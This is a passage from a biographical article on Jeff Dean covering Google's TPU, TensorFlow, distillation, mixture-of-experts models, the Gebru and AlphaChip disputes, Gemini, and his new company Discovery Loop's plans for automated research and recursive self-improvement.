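Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Intel's Haswell processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, which Google used in the same data centers. They tested six networks representing 95% of the work Google's TPUs did. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Haswell and 15 times as fast as the K80. On one image network, it was 71 times as fast as the Haswell, but on one network for processing sequences, it was no faster than the K80. On four of the six networks, the TPU spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

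Response time explains part of the TPU's advantage. One application had to answer within 7 milliseconds. GPUs are most efficient on large batches of requests, but large batches take too long, so the K80 could run that application at only 37% of its top speed, while the TPU reached 80% of its own.

The paper's headline figure for energy, 30 to 80 times as much work per watt, excludes the power used by the server around the chip. With that power included, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the Haswell and 14 to 16 times as much as the K80. Google had aimed for a tenfold improvement over GPUs at the same cost. Because prices were confidential, Jouppi and colleagues used work per watt instead, and by that measure the project met its goal. Later TPUs could also train networks.

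### TensorFlow

By this time DistBelief was holding Google's researchers back. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016) notes that in 2012 teams set records on two different image tasks, one using 16,000 processor cores for three days and the other using two GPUs for six days. DistBelief could not spread training over many GPUs, according to the blog post *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), which also credits it with bringing parameter servers to deep learning. It was also hard to modify, and researchers who wanted to try momentum, a common training method that builds up speed in a consistent direction, had to rewrite C++ code inside the parameter servers.

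TensorFlow, Google's replacement, represents a program as a dataflow graph. Each node in the graph is an operation, and the connections between nodes carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Suppose a very small network has a weight $w = 3$ and a constant $b = 1$, and should turn an input of 2 into 10. Its graph has four operations:

| Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | $w = 3$, input 2 | 6 |
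| Add | 6, $b = 1$ | 7 (the prediction) |
| Subtract | 7, target 10 | −3 |
| Square | −3 | 9 (the error) |

TensorFlow can follow the graph backwards and add the operations for training. Here the slope of the error is −12 for $w$ and −6 for $b$. With a step size of 0.01, the update changes $w$ to 3.12 and $b$ to 1.06. The next prediction is 7.3, which is closer to 10.

The programmer doesn't have to specify which machine does what. If Multiply runs on one machine and Add on another, TensorFlow inserts operations to send and receive the 6. If a user asks only for the prediction, TensorFlow skips Subtract and Square. The same program could run on a GPU cluster, a TPU or a phone. Since the weights and their updates are also part of the graph, researchers could try a new training method without changing TensorFlow's internal code. TensorFlow could also remove duplicate calculations because it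 had the whole graph in advance, much as Dean's compiler had worked from a whole program.

Rajat Monga led the TensorFlow team, working with Dean and many other engineers, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Rajat Monga*. The 2016 paper lists 22 authors in alphabetical order, including Dean and Ghemawat.

Google had published only a description of MapReduce, and others wrote Hadoop from it. In November 2015 the company released TensorFlow's code for anyone to use. Dean explained the decision in a conversation with the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song on August 7, 2026, hours after announcing that he was leaving Google. According to Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), he said that research papers never include every detail, so people who reimplemented the same method often got different results. With shared code, they could check a result and build on it.

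### PyTorch and two mistakes

TensorFlow's graphs made programming awkward. In an early TensorFlow program, the line `y = w * x` added a multiplication to the graph, and the program calculated the result only when it ran the graph later. PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, runs each line immediately, so a programmer can print `y` to see its value and use ordinary loops and conditions. Many researchers preferred this, and PyTorch became their usual choice within a few years. TensorFlow added immediate execution later in 2017 and made it the default in 2019.

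Dean told Song it was a mistake not to adopt immediate execution from the start. He also regretted creating "contrib", a directory for code from outside developers. It filled up with five or ten ways of doing the same thing, and people could not tell which to use. He would now keep TensorFlow's core small and let other libraries build on it.

Dean still thinks the graph was basically the right idea, and there is a good case for that, but making researchers build it themselves was a mistake. JAX, a later Google system, and newer versions of PyTorch let people write ordinary-looking code and can then convert it into a graph to make it faster.

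### Distillation

An easy way to improve accuracy is to train several neural networks on the same data and average their answers, but running ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as running one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Dean showed how to transfer most of the benefit to a single network. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had joined Google in 2013. The paper lists him and Vinyals as equal contributors. The three credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea.

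Distillation makes use of the probabilities that a large network gives to wrong answers. A network that sees a BMW may think a garbage truck very unlikely, but still much more likely than a carrot. An ordinary label, which says only "BMW", leaves this out. The probabilities are usually too small to affect training much, so distillation first makes them larger with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

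$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. With made-up scores of 10, 5 and 0, the effect is as follows:

| Class | Score | $T = 1$ | $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.3% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 5 | 0.7% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.0% |

The small network trains at the higher temperature to match these softer probabilities, then returns to a temperature of 1 for normal use.

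On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but distillation cut the smaller network's errors to 74. Hinton and colleagues also averaged ten speech networks, which raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single distilled network the size of one of the ten reached 60.8%. The word error rate fell only from 10.9% to 10.7%. The most impressive result came from training on just 3% of the speech data, where ordinary labels gave 44.5% accuracy and the large network's probabilities gave 57.0%.

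Distillation is now an important way to make language models cheaper. The text used to train a model shows only which word came next, but a large model can supply probabilities for every word that could have come next. Google uses distillation to make Flash, its faster and cheaper line of Gemini models. Dean told Latent Space that each new Flash model is at least as good as the previous generation's larger Pro model.

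### Mixture of experts

Distillation makes a network smaller after training. A sparse mixture of experts lets a network grow very large while using only a small part of it for each input. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built layers containing up to thousands of small networks, or experts, and a gating network that chooses a few of them for each word. The output is

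$$y = \sum_{i} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is the weight the gate gives it. Most of the gate's weights are zero, and the computer skips those experts entirely. Suppose the gate scores four experts 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the best two. Converting their scores to probabilities gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer runs two experts and combines their outputs in those proportions.

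Without correction, the gate tends to pick the same few experts, which then get more training, improve faster and are picked even more often. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use, which cut the busiest expert's load from almost 18 times the average to about 1.1 times and improved the model's predictions.

Another problem is that each expert receives few examples. If the gate picks 4 of 256 experts for each of 1,024 examples, an expert gets 16 on average, too few for a GPU to work efficiently. The team again combined data and model parallelism, giving every GPU a copy of the ordinary layers but keeping only one copy of each expert, which received examples from all the GPUs. With 16 GPUs each processing 1,024 examples, an expert would get 256 on average.

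The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On 100 billion words of news, a model with 65,536 experts had 39% lower perplexity than an ordinary model that did about the same amount of calculation. Doubling the number of experts to 131,072 raised perplexity. In English-to-French translation, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.7 billion weights beat Google's existing system, which had 278 million, while doing less than half as much calculation per word.

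Huxiu credits Dean with proposing the architecture, while Patel credits Noam Shazeer with inventing or co-inventing it. Shazeer is the first of the paper's seven authors and Dean is the last. The paper lists Azalia Mirhoseini and Krzysztof Maziarz as equally major contributors. Hinton and three others had published the basic idea of a mixture of experts in 1991, and the 2017 team made a sparse version work at a very large scale.

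Dean told Song that the method made training almost ten times as efficient as with ordinary networks. Most leading AI models now use it. They typically place the experts inside a Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced later in 2017, and use only a few of them for each word or piece of a word. This saves calculation but not memory, because the model may use any of the experts for the next word.

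## Leading Google's AI research, Gemini and Discovery Loop, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 John Giannandrea, who ran both search and AI at Google, left for Apple. Google split the job, giving search to Ben Gomes and AI to Dean, who was already leading Google Brain. As head of Google AI, Dean still worked on systems and co-wrote papers, but he was also responsible for what a large research division published. Two papers, one by members of his staff and one he co-wrote, led to long public disputes.

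### Timnit Gebru and the language model paper

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and was best known for showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of color. In 2020 she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of large language models, with the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues. Bender gave a draft to a reporter, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the paper's four main concerns. Training the models takes a lot of electricity. They learn from so much web text that nobody can properly check it for racist or sexist language. Their commercial success draws effort away from research that might produce real understanding. Their fluent writing also makes it easy to fool people. Google was already using one such model, BERT, in its search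 engine.

Google told Gebru to retract the paper. On December 2, 2020, she announced that the company had forced her out, and Dean emailed his reasons to staff the next day. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* has the full text of his email. Dean wrote that the authors shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it ignored too much relevant research, including newer work on making large models efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review. Google accepted what he called "her decision to resign".

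Before she left, Gebru described the process very differently in an email to colleagues. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Then a manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and gave her about a week to retract it. Google would let her hear the criticisms only from a confidential document, without learning who had written them. In *Black Lives Apparently Don't Matter*, alphabetworkers quoted her as replying, "I hadn't resigned". She had set conditions and planned to discuss them after her vacation, but Google cut off her email before she got back.

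Dean had a good point about energy. The draft cited a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one automated search for a better network design would have produced 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published in April 2021, David Patterson, Dean and colleagues put the true figure for Google's search at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower. Most of the difference arose because Google had run the search on small networks, while Strubell's team had assumed full-size ones. But the correction appeared four months after Gebru left and did not affect the draft's other three concerns.

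His argument about review standards was weaker. The draft had 128 references and did mention some of the work on efficiency and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Missing citations can usually be fixed by revising a paper, so they were a strange reason to withdraw it, especially as the conference had its own reviewers. Calling Gebru's exit a resignation was also not quite accurate, since she had proposed to negotiate a later date and Google chose an immediate one.

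More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Dean told staff that Google should have handled the matter "with more sensitivity" and apologized, though not directly to Gebru, NDTV reported. According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), the company promised to streamline its process for publishing research and to tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals. Gebru replied, in a post quoted by KTVZ, that Google was now doing some of the things she had presumably lost her job for requesting, and that nobody had taken responsibility. On the same day Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of removing confidential documents from its network, Fortune (2021) reported.

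### AlphaChip

The other dispute was about a technical claim. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature* in June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie, Dean and colleagues described a program that decides where to put a chip's large components, called macros. Google later named the program AlphaChip. Macros are mostly blocks of memory, and their positions affect the length of the wires between them, which affects the chip's speed and power use. Human engineers could spend weeks or months on one layout.

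AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. A neural network reads a description of the components and their connections, then places the macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional method fills in the small logic cells around them. Only then does the program receive its score:

$$R = -(L + \lambda C + \gamma D)$$

$L$ estimates total wire length, $C$ measures how crowded the wiring is, $D$ measures how densely the components are packed, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of $C$ and $D$. The score is a substitute for real performance, because a full evaluation with professional design software takes too long to repeat thousands of times. AlphaChip trains on earlier chips before working on a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that it could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human designs on power,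 performance and area.

Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher at Google, led an internal team that disagreed. They found that older methods, including simulated annealing, could do as well or better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful changes over time. Google declined to publish their paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued for wrongful dismissal.

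Andrew Kahng, a chip design specialist at the University of California, San Diego, welcomed the original paper in a commentary for *Nature*. He and his colleagues then tested the code Google had released, rebuilding some missing parts, and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing usually did better. They also found that the released code started from positions that commercial software had already worked out. Igor Markov, a chip researcher at the design software company Synopsys, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google's researchers had withheld data needed to check the original paper's claims and had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives.

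*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated, and Kahng withdrew his commentary. After another round of review, the journal let the paper stand and in September 2024 published an addendum with more detail about the method.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answered the critics two months later in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected mainly that Kahng's team had not let AlphaChip practice on other chips first, although the method was designed to learn from experience. They also said the team had used a twentieth as many of the programs that gather experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on older kinds of chip. They added that Google had used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of its TPU chips.

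Leaving out the practice stage was a serious flaw in the test, but Google shares the blame because it didn't release a pre-trained version until September 2024. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it is useful, but weaker evidence that it beats the best conventional tools, because the TPU designs are confidential and outsiders cannot run the comparison.

### Pathways and PaLM

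While these disputes went on, Dean was working on a successor to Google's earlier training systems. TensorFlow had made it easier to spread a network over many machines, but researchers using hundreds of TPUs often still had to manage dozens of separate copies of their program. Pathways, which Google began building in 2018, lets a single program control all the chips. The researcher writes code for a set of virtual devices, and Pathways assigns each one to a physical chip. In *LIVE*, a Sequoia Capital conversation recorded in May 2025, Dean explained that a researcher can test a program on eight chips, then run it on thousands by changing one number.

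Dean also used the name for his broader 2021 proposal to replace thousands of specialized models with one that could handle many tasks and kinds of data. Like a mixture of experts, the model would activate only the parts it needed.

PaLM, the first well-known model trained with Pathways, followed only part of that plan. Google announced it in April 2022 as a language model that used all 540 billion of its weights for every word. Google trained it on 6,144 TPUs in two groups, with data parallelism between the groups and model parallelism within each, the same two methods as in Dean's undergraduate thesis.

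PaLM solved 58% of a set of grade-school math problems when it wrote out its reasoning and used a calculator, slightly above the previous record of 55%. But researchers at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had just shown that models of this kind were too large for the amount of text they learned from. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion word pieces, while PaLM was trained on 780 billion. Google was paying for two research groups to develop very large language models separately, and DeepMind had found a significant inefficiency in the other group's approach.

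### Chief scientist and Gemini

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's leaders declared a "code red" over the threat to search. On April 20, 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Dean gave up managing the research division and became Google's chief scientist, reporting to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

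People have often misreported that title. Dean served both Google DeepMind and Google Research, which remained separate, and Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Shaping AI for the People* lists him under both. He was not chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, although the introduction to the Sequoia conversation calls him that. Hassabis took that post in August 2026.

Dean's main project after the merger was Gemini, a family of models that work with text, images, sound and video. He and Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind led the technical work. Noam Shazeer joined them as a third technical lead in 2024, when he returned to Google from his own company, Character.AI.

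Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023 and reported that the largest, Ultra, was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Ultra scored 90.0% using 32 sampled answers per question, and the experts scored 89.8%. With the more usual method, which showed each model five worked examples, Ultra scored 83.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so Google had roughly caught up but was not clearly ahead. Gemini 1.5, announced two months later, used a mixture-of-experts design and could take in a million word pieces at once, enough for several long books.

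### Forecasts and safety

At the Sequoia event in May 2025, someone asked Dean how soon an AI could work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer. He said it was "not that far" off and "probably possible in the next year-ish". He added that, besides writing code, such a system would have to run tests, track down performance problems and learn its tools, partly by reading documentation.

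Dean's forecast of when AI engineers would arrive held up well. By the summer of 2026, programming agents could take many tasks from a written request to tested code, and companies were using the same technology to build products for other office work. But Google had fallen behind. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that engineers at Google DeepMind said the company had not made coding a priority in 2025, and that they blamed this for delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Dean later admitted that he had not fully foreseen how important programming would become to the models' ability to solve hard problems.

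In February 2025 Dean and Shazeer discussed the longer-term future with Patel, including the possibility that AI would help design better chips and algorithms, which would then produce better AI. Dean was enthusiastic about this. On safety, he placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He considered safety largely an engineering problem and compared it to aircraft software, which does a dangerous job but which engineers have learned to make very reliable. Patel pointed out that the comparison is limited because an aircraft does not design its own successors.

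Dean had taken a similar middle position in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which he wrote with Cuéllar, Hennessy and six others after they interviewed about two dozen experts. They opposed both leaving AI to the market and regulating it too heavily, and set 18 goals for research in areas such as education and health care. To protect employment, they recommended using AI to raise productivity where lower prices would greatly increase demand. Their examples were programming and air travel, which had gained many jobs over the decades even as each worker became more productive. The argument depends on people still doing much of the work, so it is less reassuring if AI can replace programmers altogether.

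Some colleagues hoped Dean would also oppose military uses of AI. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who tried to enlist Dean against the deal, resigned over it in June, Nolan reported.

### Leaving Google

On August 5, 2026, Pichai announced that Dean and Ghemawat were leaving to start a company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, written with Hassabis, Pichai explained that after 27 years Dean wanted "to try something new". Google would invest in the company, supply it with cloud computing and work with it on software for machine learning. Vinyals also left, as did Quoc Le, who had led the cat experiment at Google Brain.

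The same memo announced Hassabis's move from running Google DeepMind to the less operational post of chair. A Google spokesperson said the two changes were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. The changes came when Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June, so Gemini had lost all three of its technical leads in about two months. Alphabet's shares fell about 4%, GeekWire reported.

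The New York Times judged that Dean's influence at Google had already waned. That is plausible, since after 2023 he no longer ran a division and Hassabis controlled the laboratory building Gemini, but it doesn't establish why he left. Dean told Wired that the idea for the company had come together only in the previous few weeks. In June he had advised University of Washington graduates to work on tools that speed up science and engineering, without mentioning any plans of his own.

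His employment ended at midnight, about 12 and a half hours before he appeared at Stanford on August 7, according to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech.

### Discovery Loop

Dean, Ghemawat, Le and Vinyals founded Discovery Loop in Palo Alto as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Dean is its chief executive. The company aims to automate what it calls the experimental loop, in which researchers propose an experiment, run it, study the result and choose the next one. AI agents would run thousands of these loops at once.

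Discovery Loop plans to start with machine learning research and use the results to improve its own technology. Later it hopes to work on goals such as better medicines, cheaper solar power and clean water. Starting with machine learning is practical because the experiments run entirely on computers and usually produce a number that shows whether they worked, whereas biology researchers may have to wait for cells to grow.

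Le had worked on a narrower version of the idea, called neural architecture search, at Google about ten years earlier. A program tried different network designs and kept the ones that performed best, but engineers had to write elaborate code defining which designs it could try. Dean said researchers can now describe the goal in ordinary language and let an agent design the experiments.

On December 2, Dean announced that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion from Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Alphabet and others. More than 200 individuals also invested, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The company did not disclose its valuation, but *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an August report of talks at around $10 billion.

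Its 43 employees had built their own file system, version control and software for scheduling work across a cluster, and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. Dean said that "various metrics" showed they were at least ten times as productive per person as people elsewhere. He did not name the metrics, and the number of loops measures activity, so neither figure is much evidence yet that the method makes discoveries faster. The long-term goal is to make experts 20 to 50 times as productive.

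### How fast the loop can run

Journalists often connect Discovery Loop with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human help. Dean discussed the idea with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li on October 28, 2026, at a conference listed in Stanford HAI's *Confronting Our AI Future* (2026). Li, an investor in Discovery Loop, thought Silicon Valley used the term too loosely and asked whether people were exaggerating what recursive self-improvement could do.

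In his answer, as DeepTech reported it, Dean first described a system that tries many network designs to find one that reads MRI scans more accurately. The scan reader improves, but the system doing the research stays the same, so this is not recursive. The process becomes recursive only if the research system also gets better at research and uses that ability to improve itself again. By this definition, Discovery Loop's plan to apply its automated research to its own technology is at least partly aimed at recursive self-improvement.

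He did not believe the process could accelerate without limit, because computers still need time to train and test models. Automation mainly removes delays between experiments. If an 18-hour experiment starts at eight in the morning, it finishes at two the next morning, and people may not look at it until eight. An agent can start the next one immediately, which raises the number of experiments completed in three days from three to four. Going faster than that requires shorter experiments, better choices of what to try, or more computers running experiments side by side.

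This is a convincing argument against infinite speed, but it doesn't rule out a very large acceleration. Better algorithms can shorten the experiments, and so can better chips, which Discovery Loop is also trying to design. In November, the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with a range of 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought the use of AI in research was probably an important reason. Dean told Li that only further work would show how far such improvement could go.
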